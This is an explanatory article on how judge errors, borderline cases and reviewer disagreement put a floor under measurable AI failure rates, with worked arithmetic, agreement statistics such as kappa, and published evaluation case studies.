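# Label noise floors: how errors and disagreement in judging limit the measurement of very low AI failure rates

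## How errors in judging limit the failure rates that can be measured

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its outputs that are harmful or incorrect under a written standard. Developers use these rates to decide whether a model is ready for release and to support claims that it is safer than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces the underlying test to one question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", and warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. A person or an automated grader has to answer that question for each output, and some of the answers will be wrong.

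The judge is the person or model that labels an output as a failure or as acceptable. Large language models now do much of this work because they can grade millions of outputs at little cost. Human and automated judges both make mistakes, and even careful people applying the same standard disagree about borderline cases. These errors and disagreements are called label noise. Label noise is mostly a minor problem when a system fails on a fifth of its outputs, but it can account for nearly all the failures counted when a system fails once in a thousand outputs.

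The true failure rate is the share of outputs that actually fail the standard. The observed rate is the share that the judge flags, meaning that it labels them as failures. The gap between the two rates depends on how the judge errs. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags. Many papers call this the false positive rate or report its complement, specificity.

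Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags. When failures are rare, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong about nine in ten of the outputs it flags. A low false-alarm rate therefore doesn't imply high precision, though readers easily confuse the two.

To measure a judge's errors, testers need outputs whose correct label they know or are willing to treat as known. This label, called the reference label, usually comes from people. Outputs that have both a reference label and the judge's label form a calibration set. Adjudication is a second, more careful review that settles the label of a flagged or disputed output.

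### Sampling error and the rule of three

Testers examine only a sample of a deployed system's outputs, so the failure rate they measure can differ by chance from the true rate, which is called sampling error. If a tester examines n independent outputs and the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so finding no failures in n outputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Showing at this confidence level that a system fails less than once in a thousand outputs therefore takes about 3,000 outputs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

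Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in a trial.

The arithmetic accounts only for chance in which outputs were sampled. It assumes that every failure in the sample was detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to consider how thorough the detection methods were before applying the rule. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of all failures. If it flags nothing in 3,000 outputs, the upper bound is 0.1% for the failures it can catch and 0.2% for all failures. If it cannot detect some type of failure at all, no number of unflagged outputs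 can bound the rate of that type.

False alarms cause a different problem for the rule. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag about 30 of 3,000 outputs from a flawless system, and the chance that it flags none, as the rule requires, is less than one in a trillion. The tester can't tell from the flags alone how many are real failures.

### The equation behind the count

Take any batch of outputs and divide it into real failures and acceptable outputs. The judge flags a share of the failures equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the acceptable outputs equal to its false-alarm rate. Adding the two groups of flags gives, on average:

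observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this equation, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) starts from it. Both write it for the share of correct answers, so sensitivity and specificity swap roles when the target is failures. The equation is an identity and holds for any judge. Assumptions are needed only to apply the two error rates measured on one set of outputs to another set.

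Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 outputs contains 100 failures and 99,900 acceptable outputs. The judge flags 90 of the failures and 999 of the acceptable outputs, or 1,089 in all. The observed failure rate is therefore 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are actual failures.

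Now suppose the developers halve the true failure rate to 0.05%, a large improvement for users. The judge flags 45 failures but still flags about 1,000 acceptable outputs, so the observed rate falls only to 1.04%. The table gives the expected counts for the same judge over a wider range of true failure rates.

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged, per 100,000 outputs | False alarms, per 100,000 outputs | Observed rate | Precision |
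|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 9.90% | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.05% | 45 | about 1,000 | 1.04% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 1,000 | 1.01% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 0 |

At a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is almost right because 1,000 missed failures and 900 false alarms nearly cancel. With this judge, they cancel exactly at a true rate of about 9%. Lee and colleagues derive the general formula for this point, which for failures is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The raw count overstates the failure rate below this point and understates it above. It therefore overstates very low failure rates unless false alarms are so rare that misses outnumber them.

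A plot of the observed failure rate against the true rate is a straight line that starts at the false-alarm rate and has a slope of sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. Fiedler uses this slope, known as Youden's J, to summarize judge quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The judge in the example has a J of 0.89, which is very good, but its raw count is still close to useless at a true rate of 0.1% because of the false-alarm rate, which sets where the line starts.

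Some published estimates are this low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages indicate possible psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures measure how often such conversations occur, not how often the model fails, but the same equation applies. At 0.01%, the judge in the table would flag about 110 ordinary messages for each real one it caught. For half its flags to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000. OpenAI compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warned that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, but it did not publish a false-alarm rate with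 them.

### Why misses hardly move the count

When failures are rare, false alarms distort the observed failure rate much more than misses do. In the example, only 0.1% of outputs are failures, so misses can lower the observed rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, while false alarms can occur in the other 99.9% of outputs. Halving the judge's sensitivity from 90% to 45% lowers the observed rate from 1.09% to 1.04%, but doubling its false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% raises the observed rate from 1.09% to 2.09%.

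The judge also reported that first figure, 1.04%, when the developers halved the true rate. It would report the same figure if its false-alarm rate were 0.955% instead of 1% and nothing else changed. The reported rate alone therefore cannot show whether the system fails half as often, the judge detects half the share of failures it used to, or the judge raises slightly fewer false alarms.

Misses have little effect on the raw count only because there are so few failures to miss. They matter a great deal for safety, since nobody follows up on the harmful or wrong outputs that the judge misses. They also matter for estimating the true rate, because if a judge catches half the failures, the tester has to infer the other half.

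### Why a larger sample does not help

Testers can reduce sampling error by examining more outputs. With an observed rate of 1.09%, a sample of 10,000 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. A sample of a million narrows it to plus or minus 0.02 points, or roughly 1.07% to 1.11%. The true rate of 0.1% is far below that interval, and examining more outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

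Lee and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulation. Their simulated judge accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, and the judge graded 1,000 answers in each run. At all but a few levels, the ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. They note that existing frameworks for putting error bars on model evaluations assume the evaluator's labels are correct.

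The same problem occurs in surveys of people. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner examined a claim, based on a very large survey, that some non-citizens vote in American elections. They imagine a survey of 20,000 people, 19,500 of them citizens, in which one citizen in a thousand mistakenly ticks the non-citizen box. About 19 citizens would then be counted with the 500 actual non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, the data would show about 13 "non-citizen voters" even if no non-citizen voted.

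The actual survey had asked the same people about citizenship in 2010 and 2012, and 0.1% of those who first said they were citizens later said they were not. Among the 85 respondents who answered "non-citizen" both times, the researchers found no valid vote for 2010. Defenders of the original claim later argued that it holds even after properly allowing for response error, so the political question remained in dispute. Whoever was right, the number of wrong answers grows with the sample, as does the number of genuine ones. An error rate of 0.1% produces about one wrong answer in a survey of 1,000 people, too few to support a finding, but about 20 in a survey of 20,000, enough to look like a small population with its own habits.

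### Two meanings of "floor"

The term "noise floor" can mean two things. One is the false alarms included in the count of failures. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the observed failure rate stays at about 1% or higher however good the system becomes. This floor is harmless if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly, because the tester can then subtract it.

The second floor comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester runs the judge on 1,000 outputs that people have labelled acceptable, and the judge flags 10. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A system that never fails could therefore produce an observed rate anywhere in that range. An observed rate of 1.09% is consistent with a true failure rate of zero and with one near 0.7%. For the observed rate to exceed the range, the system would need a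 true failure rate of about 0.9%.

That last figure is the label noise floor in the strict sense, meaning the lowest true failure rate that can be distinguished from zero given what is known about the judge's errors. Subtracting the judge's estimated errors does not remove this floor. It falls only as the tester learns more about the judge, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of reference labels. With 10,000 acceptable outputs in the calibration set and unlimited test outputs, the floor for this judge is about 0.2%. Lowering it below 0.1% takes about 50,000 acceptable outputs in the calibration set.

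Lee and colleagues make the same point more generally. As the number of test outputs grows without limit, the width of their corrected interval depends only on the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration outputs are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare a system that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time, but it is 100 times as large as a true failure rate of 0.1%. They also assume that human reviewers agree, or that some fixed procedure settles their disagreements. This assumption matters at such low failure rates because a larger calibration set cannot correct errors in the reference labels.

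### Where "one percent" comes from

The true failure rate below which most flags are false alarms depends on the judge, although it is often taken to be 1%. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports from experience that once real failures become rare, false alarms far outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate is as low as 1%. If a judge catches 90% of real failures, half of its flags are real when the true failure rate is about 1.1 times its false-alarm rate. That is a true failure rate of about 5% for a judge with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 0.1% for a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

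Flag rates can differ widely between automated judges, even within one organisation. Rohlfs and colleagues ran 21 judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and school students. Each judge looked for one kind of failure in the same 2,482 synthetic test cases. The judge for discriminatory framing flagged 0.04% of the cases, and the judge for shallow answers flagged 54.71%. An audit of all 4,002 flags confirmed 24, a precision of 0.6%. The team then changed some of the judge models, required repeated runs to agree before a case counted as failed, and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures qualified. After these changes, flag rates ranged from 0.00% to 0.81%, and the audit confirmed 43 of 88 flags, or 49%.

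Those 21 judges gave 52,122 verdicts in each round. False alarms fell from about 7.6% of verdicts in the first round to about 0.09% in the second. Confirmed failures in the second round came to about 0.08% of verdicts, so about half the flags in that round were real. The comparison between rounds is rough because the new instructions changed what counted as a failure, and the team audited the first round partly by fixed rules and the second entirely by hand. The team also tuned the judges on the same cases that produced the final rates, so false alarms may well be more common on new material.

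Eight of the 21 judges flagged nothing in the second round. By the rule of three, no flags in 2,482 cases gives an upper bound of about 0.12% on each one's false-alarm rate, and the tuning makes even that bound optimistic. If one of these judges later flagged 0.05% of a system's outputs, all of those flags could be false alarms.

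## Deciding what counts as a failure

The MagicSchool team reduced its false alarms partly by narrowing its standard to clear failures. Every failure rate depends on a standard for what counts as a failure, so writing that standard is the first step of the measurement. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers who study how AI affects its users, asks evaluators to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. It lists vague grading criteria and too little nuance in borderline cases among the common faults of these evaluations.

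A standard is rarely right on the first attempt. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, revises its questions and grading guidance together. People or AI systems answer the questions, then staff review the results and remove ambiguities. The institute usually goes through this cycle two or three times before the test is final.

Safety standards are hard to write because harm depends on what happens after the answer. Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. In one of its examples, a user asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, a harmless request with a risky answer. Suppose a system gives the correct adult dose of a painkiller without asking who will take it. A standard that forbids "dangerous medical advice" is too vague to settle whether this answer is a failure. If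 the standard instead required the system to ask the patient's age before giving any dose, the answer would clearly fail, but so would many answers that adults would find useful.

The standard also has to cover unhelpful caution. If only harmful answers count as failures, a system that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance therefore calls for measuring both harmful compliance and overrefusal, which means refusing or hedging on requests that the system should answer.

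### Slips and borderline cases

A reviewer who misreads "mg" as "g" will call a safe dose dangerous, but will correct this slip on a second look. The painkiller answer is a borderline case. Two reviewers can read it carefully, agree on everything it says, and still disagree about whether it breaks the rule against dangerous medical advice. Rereading does not settle the disagreement because neither reviewer has misread anything.

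Automated judges are also inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how much language models' scores vary when they judge the same item more than once. Running a judge several times and taking its most common verdict removes some of this inconsistency, but it doesn't make a borderline case clear. Even if a model accepts the painkiller answer ten times out of ten, another careful judge may reject it just as consistently.

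Discussion settles some disagreements, but experts can still disagree often afterwards, even when each of them feels sure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only labels given with strong confidence. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judging the promise of a research proposal is probably harder than judging whether an answer is harmful, so this figure does not carry over to safety labels.

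*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two sources of borderline cases, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Testers can reduce ambiguity by showing reviewers more of the conversation, and vagueness by rewriting the standard. They can also list unclear cases separately. In one system card (a report that accompanies a model), Anthropic separates tests with ambiguous context from tests with clearly violating or clearly benign requests.

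### How borderline cases swamp a low rate

Suppose that 0.1% of a system's outputs are clear failures, 2% are borderline, and the judge makes no mistakes on clear cases. In 100,000 outputs, there are then 100 clear failures and 2,000 borderline cases. If the judge labels a quarter of the borderline cases as failures, the count rises from 100 to 600. The observed failure rate is then 0.6%, six times the rate of clear failures.

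If the judge becomes slightly more lenient and labels a fifth of the borderline cases as failures instead of a quarter, the count falls by 100, as much as if the developers had eliminated every clear failure. A small difference in leniency between two reviewers, or in one reviewer over time, can therefore look like a complete fix.

If the judge makes no slips, the observed failure rate is c + b × q, where c is the rate of clear failures, b is the share of outputs that are borderline, and q is the share of borderline outputs that the judge labels as failures. When c is 10%, an extra 0.5 points from borderline outputs hardly matters. When c is 0.1% and q is a quarter, the borderline outputs labeled as failures outnumber the clear failures once b exceeds 0.4%.

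The true failure rate in this example is 0.1% if no borderline case is a failure and 2.1% if all of them are. The standard has no rule for classifying these cases, so the rate has no single true value. The equation in the previous section applies only when every output is either a failure or acceptable. To use it, testers must first sort the borderline cases by some rule, and the result depends largely on that rule. Collecting more reference labels does not narrow the range.

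### What a forced verdict hides

Most rating tasks require one verdict per output. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what goes wrong when the rating criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a person or a model may find more than one rating reasonable. The paper calls this rating indeterminacy. It can arise within a single reviewer, who may find both "failure" and "acceptable" defensible and still have to choose one.

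*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, splits variation in human ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing raters to choose a single rating. To separate these, the researchers ask each rater for a response set, meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable. With two possible ratings, there are three response sets: only "failure", only "acceptable", or both.

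Suppose that a fraction a of raters consider only "failure" a reasonable verdict on an output, while a fraction c consider both verdicts reasonable and choose "failure" with probability f when forced to pick. Without lapses of attention, the share of "failure" verdicts is a + f × c. A result of 25% could mean that a quarter of the raters are sure the output is a failure and the rest are sure it is acceptable. It could also mean that every rater finds both verdicts reasonable and a quarter of them happened to choose "failure". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced verdicts cannot distinguish these cases, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the task offers a separate option for each set of verdicts a rater could consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no task, it is enough to add "maybe" and instruct raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

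Forced verdicts can also make a good judge look bad. In the system with 2% borderline outputs, human reviewers might label every borderline case "acceptable". An automated judge that makes no mistakes on clear cases but flags every borderline one would then have a measured false-alarm rate of about 2%, even though a careful reviewer could defend each flag. A second judge that accepts the borderline cases but wrongly flags 0.5% of the plainly acceptable outputs would have a measured rate of about 0.5%. A tester who trusts these figures would choose the second judge, even though it makes more real mistakes.

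The published experiments cover 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Standard validation with forced verdicts selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller. The tasks did not focus specifically on failures as rare as one in a thousand, where a few borderline outputs affect the count more.

Which judge is best can depend on an unchecked assumption. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models, all now outdated, on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so the researchers had to assume how many raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to people's decisions about which comments to allow when the assumed share was 20% or less, but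 Mistral Small came closest when it was 30% or more.

The researchers suggest that evaluators add the missing option, collect response sets, or keep the share of raters behind each verdict instead of reducing it to one label. If only forced verdicts exist, they recommend comparing the judge's spread of verdicts with the human spread. Someone still has to decide what share of raters must call an output a failure for it to count as one, which the researchers describe as a policy decision. In their simulations, forced verdicts gave a lower estimate of the rate of toxic outputs than response sets did. A tester who switches from forced verdicts to response sets should therefore expect the reported failure rate to rise even if the system has not changed.

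In the simulations, raters' lapses of attention affected the ranking of judges less than forced choice did. But they had a large effect on estimates of how common a property was, especially when raters tended to err in one direction. A failure rate is such an estimate, so testers still have to deal with these lapses.

### How labels vary with who gives them

Reviewers bring different experience to the same standard. To study these differences, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the part they analyse most closely, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. They recruited raters across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation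 the same label.

The remaining 104 raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations with "yes", "no" or "unsure". An overall rating counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". Of the 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Each conversation in a second set of 990 received 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States.

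Safety experts at the company also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. Replacing the crowd's labels with the experts' would therefore raise the measured share of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points.

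This gap can't be attributed to background alone, because the experts write rating guidelines for a living and so differ from the crowd in training as well as in experience and values. The researchers also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and the result depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on one statistic, and white raters did on two others. The groups ranged from 13 to 25 people, too few to support strong conclusions about the populations they came from.

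Aroyo and colleagues review other studies that also found differences between groups of raters. Goyal and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ raters rated toxicity differently from people who belonged to neither group, and the differences were statistically significant. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found that raters' first language, age and education affected how well models trained on their labels detected abusive language.

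DICES uses provocative conversations, deliberately balanced between safe and unsafe ones, so ordinary traffic should produce far less disagreement. But if experts and the public disagreed about only 1% of a system's outputs, in the same proportions as in DICES, the experts' failure rate would still be about 0.8 percentage points higher than the public's. A system for which both panels agreed that 0.1% of outputs were failures could then pass a release threshold of 0.5% with the public panel and fail it with the experts.

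### Ways to combine verdicts

When several people review each output, a tester needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one label. The table compares the common rules for a system whose outputs are 0.1% clear failures and 2% borderline. It assumes that each reviewer catches 90% of clear failures, flags 25% of borderline outputs and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, and that the reviewers' verdicts are independent.

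| Rule | Clear failures counted, per 100,000 outputs | Borderline cases counted | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 500 | 979 | 1.57% |
| Majority of three | 97 | 313 | 29 | 0.44% |
| Any of three | 100 | 1,156 | 2,908 | 4.16% |
| All three | 73 | 31 | 0.1 | 0.10% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the slips, cutting false alarms from 979 to 29. It removes far fewer borderline cases, which now make up about 70% of the count. A much larger panel would remove almost all of them, because only a quarter of reviewers object to each one. The observed rate would then approach 0.1%, and readers could not tell from it that another 2% of outputs had drawn objections from a substantial minority of reviewers.

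Counting an output as a failure when any reviewer flags it catches almost every clear failure, but the count grows with the size of the panel. Ten reviewers who each independently and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs would together flag almost 10% of them. This rule is useful for collecting outputs to examine more closely, but its raw count is a poor estimate of a low failure rate.

Unanimity gives the right answer in the table only by coincidence. The three reviewers fail to agree on 27 of the 100 clear failures, but they also unanimously count 31 borderline cases as failures, which roughly offsets the loss. Without borderline cases, the same rule would report 0.07%. Unanimity also becomes stricter as the panel grows, so a tester could lower the reported failure rate by hiring more reviewers.

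All these figures hold only if reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers who share a misleading instruction or a misconception about medicine will make the same mistake, and a vote won't remove it.

Testers can instead let reviewers answer "unclear" and report two rates. The lower rate counts only clear failures, and the upper rate adds the unclear cases. In the example, these are 0.1% and 2.1% if reviewers identify every borderline case. The two rates accurately describe what the standard settles, but they leave open whether the system fails on fewer than 1% of outputs. This option also records only the doubts that reviewers notice. In DICES, 6% of individual ratings were "unsure", although experts and the crowd's majority disagreed about 34% of conversations. The first figure counts ratings and the second counts conversations, but together they suggest that many raters gave firm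 verdicts on conversations that other people judged differently.

### Separating failures by severity

Severity tiers keep a mildly careless answer from counting the same as instructions for building a weapon. Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, cases should cover several levels of severity, and graders should have a rubric for telling the levels apart. Judges may find serious cases easier to recognise. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations for possible misuse. The model flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

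The comparison was with another model, not people, so the two models could share blind spots. The false-positive rate was 1%, so testers still need to check flags, though the tiers help them decide which to check first.

Tiers also require larger samples. If severe failures are a tenth as common as failures overall, a proportionally tight bound on their rate requires about ten times as many outputs, by the rule of three. Each boundary between tiers adds borderline cases, because reviewers who agree that an answer is harmful may disagree about how harmful it is.

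Splitting the standard into separate criteria has a similar drawback, because false alarms on the different criteria add up. Anthropic recommends pass-or-fail scores for each dimension, which can make the individual judgements clearer. But if an output must pass all 16 criteria, and each criterion has an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 1.6% of flawless outputs will fail. Reporting each criterion separately avoids this problem but gives up the single overall rate.

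### Failures that a program can check

The narrowest standards need no human judgement. A program can check whether an output contains a particular password, whether an agent deleted a protected file, or whether a booking ended in the required state. If the program is correct, it returns the same result every time and produces almost no false alarms under the written rule. Testers can then measure rates far below 0.1% by running more tests.

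The rule may still be a poor substitute for what people want. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight. The model found a loophole in the booking policy and reached a better solution for the user, but the test counted this as a failure because the result did not match the expected one. That grade is correct under the written rule, but it is a false alarm if the standard is whether the agent served the customer.

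The omissions are more serious for safety. A program that flags every painkiller answer stating a dose above the legal maximum would miss a lower dose that is dangerous for a small child, and reassurance that persuades someone who has overdosed to stay at home. Suppose such a program correctly finds 20 failures in 100,000 outputs, while careful reviewers using a wider standard would find 100. The measured rate of 0.02% is right for the narrow standard, but it is only a fifth of the rate patients would care about.

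A narrow definition of failure is still useful if the report describes the result just as narrowly. A program that checks for deleted files can support the claim that the agent deleted a protected file in fewer than one run in 10,000, but not the claim that it behaves unsafely that rarely, since deletion is only one way an agent can do harm.

### Redwood Research's choice of "no injuries"

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is an early example of choosing a definition of failure in order to pursue a very low failure rate. The researchers wanted methods for situations in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and used a harmless task as a stand-in. A language model had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence that did not introduce a physical injury to any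 character. A second model, the classifier, rejected sentences that it classified as introducing an injury. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but that the classifier let through.

The team chose injuries partly because untrained people could recognise them fairly easily. It then trained the classifier on examples that contractors had written to fool it. To be cautious, the team treated any training example a labeller marked "unsure" as injurious and set the rejection threshold very low. The classifiers rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

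For the final test, the team collected 100,033 new story snippets, and labellers marked 2,447 of them as injurious. Each of the four versions of the classifier missed two or three of these injurious snippets. Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of about 0.08%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01% to 0.3%. The researchers noted that random sampling is an inefficient way to compare such reliable classifiers, since the best and worst differed by a single snippet.

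The labels also limit what this result can support. Two people labelled each snippet and a third settled disagreements. If each person independently missed 10% of injuries, a majority of the three would miss about 2.8%, or some 70 injurious snippets in a test of this size. The count of two or three failures would leave out any of these that the classifier also let through. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the final test lacked the "unsure" option, so labellers had to give a verdict even when they were in doubt.

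Even this simple definition left some cases unclear. Using a rewriting tool, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the most heavily trained one. Failures in the stronger classifiers tended to be more borderline. In one of the worst examples from the final version, a woman who has died meets her smiling father in the afterlife. The new sentence injures nobody directly but implies that the father died earlier. In their own attacks on the classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues could still produce more direct injuries, so clear failures remained.

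The definition achieved this precision by leaving out most of what can be wrong with a story. A sentence in which one character humiliates or threatens another passes if nobody gets hurt. The definition was reasonable for an experiment on training methods, which needed a failure that people could recognise and count, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether a story generator is safe for children.

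### Noise or information

Researchers differ on how to handle cases where judges still disagree after a second look. Some treat the disagreement as noise and try to recover a single correct label, often by majority vote or an expert verdict. A single label is practical because a company must decide whether to release a model, and it cannot both block and allow the same answer. If the question is whether an output breaks the company's own policy, the people who wrote the policy have some authority to settle it.

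Aroyo and colleagues argue that differences between raters can be informative about the people a system will affect, and that evaluators should not automatically remove them as bias. They propose that experts and raters work out together what counts as a correct label. Their position allows evaluators to discard some verdicts, and they removed 19 raters for poor work. They acknowledge that more research is needed on how to tell sincere disagreement from carelessness or bad task design.

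Much of the dispute depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. An expert can overrule a rater who misapplied a written policy, but if the published claim is about harm to users, the expert has much less authority to overrule people who say that an answer would insult or endanger them. Public claims about safety are usually about harm to users, even when the labels behind them are based on a company's policy.

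Recording reviewers' disagreement matters more when failure rates are very low, because contested outputs may far outnumber clear failures. Excluding the contested outputs can be a legitimate standard, but it can also account for most of the system's apparent safety. If testers keep each reviewer's verdict, they can apply a majority rule for a release decision and still report how many outputs a substantial minority called failures.

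## Finding out how often human reviewers disagree and err

Keeping every reviewer's verdict also lets testers measure how reliable the reviewers are. Reviewers' errors carry over into any test that uses their labels as the reference. Testers usually check for this by having two people label the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts.

Suppose two reviewers label the same 10,000 outputs. Each flags 50 as failures, but only 10 outputs are on both lists.

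| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A accepts | 40 | 9,910 | 9,950 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The two reviewers agree on 9,920 of the 10,000 outputs, or 99.2%, but the failure rate still varies ninefold depending on how their judgments are combined. It is 0.1% if both must flag an output and 0.9% if one flag is enough. Raw agreement is high despite this problem because both reviewers accept almost everything. Two people who each flagged 50 outputs at random would still agree on about 99.0% of all outputs.

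### Kappa and positive agreement

Cohen's kappa is the most common statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, define it as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reviewer uses each label. Here each reviewer flags 0.5% of outputs and accepts 99.5%, so chance agreement is 0.005² + 0.995², or 99.005%. Observed agreement is 99.2%, so kappa is (0.992 − 0.99005) / (1 − 0.99005), or about 0.20. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

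Positive agreement leaves out the outputs that both reviewers accept. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, which here is 20 / 100, or 20%. When one reviewer flags an output, the other also flags it about one time in five. Negative agreement, the same measure for accepted outputs, is 99.6%.

Kappa and positive agreement are nearly equal here because kappa can be rearranged into the same ratio, minus the flags that the reviewers would share by chance. If each reviewer flags 50 of 10,000 outputs, they would share an average of only 0.25 flags by chance. The two statistics will be close as long as flags are rare and the reviewers share many more of them than chance predicts.

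Many statisticians regard it as a flaw that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a study of 60 eyes in which two examiners agreed on 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the shared verdicts were "yes". If the shared verdicts had been split evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa would have been 0.77. Shankar and Bangdiwala compared several alternatives and recommended the B-statistic, which stays closer to raw agreement when one label dominates.

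For the two reviewers above, the B-statistic and AC1 are both 0.99, and the prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.98. These alternatives to kappa are reasonable summaries if agreement on acceptable outputs matters as much as agreement on failures. But a tester who wants to know the failure rate cares mainly about the 90 outputs that at least one reviewer flagged. The reviewers disagree on most of those, so the low kappa is more useful here.

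A drawback of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are as well as on how good the reviewers are. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs, and their errors are independent. If 10% of outputs are failures, kappa is 0.80 and positive agreement is 82%. If 0.1% are failures, the same reviewers have a kappa of 0.07 and a positive agreement of 8%. High agreement on a test set with many failures therefore does not imply high agreement on ordinary traffic, where failures are rare.

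Kappa stops being informative when the labels hardly vary. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), kappa was −0.001 for a group of 473 prompts, even though every prompt received the same consensus label.

When failures are rare, testers should report positive agreement and the four counts behind it. Readers can work out any other statistic from the counts, including the failure rate under either aggregation rule. Testers should also report an interval, because few outputs count toward positive agreement. In the example, only 90 of the 10,000 do, and the 95% interval around 20% runs from about 12% to 32%.

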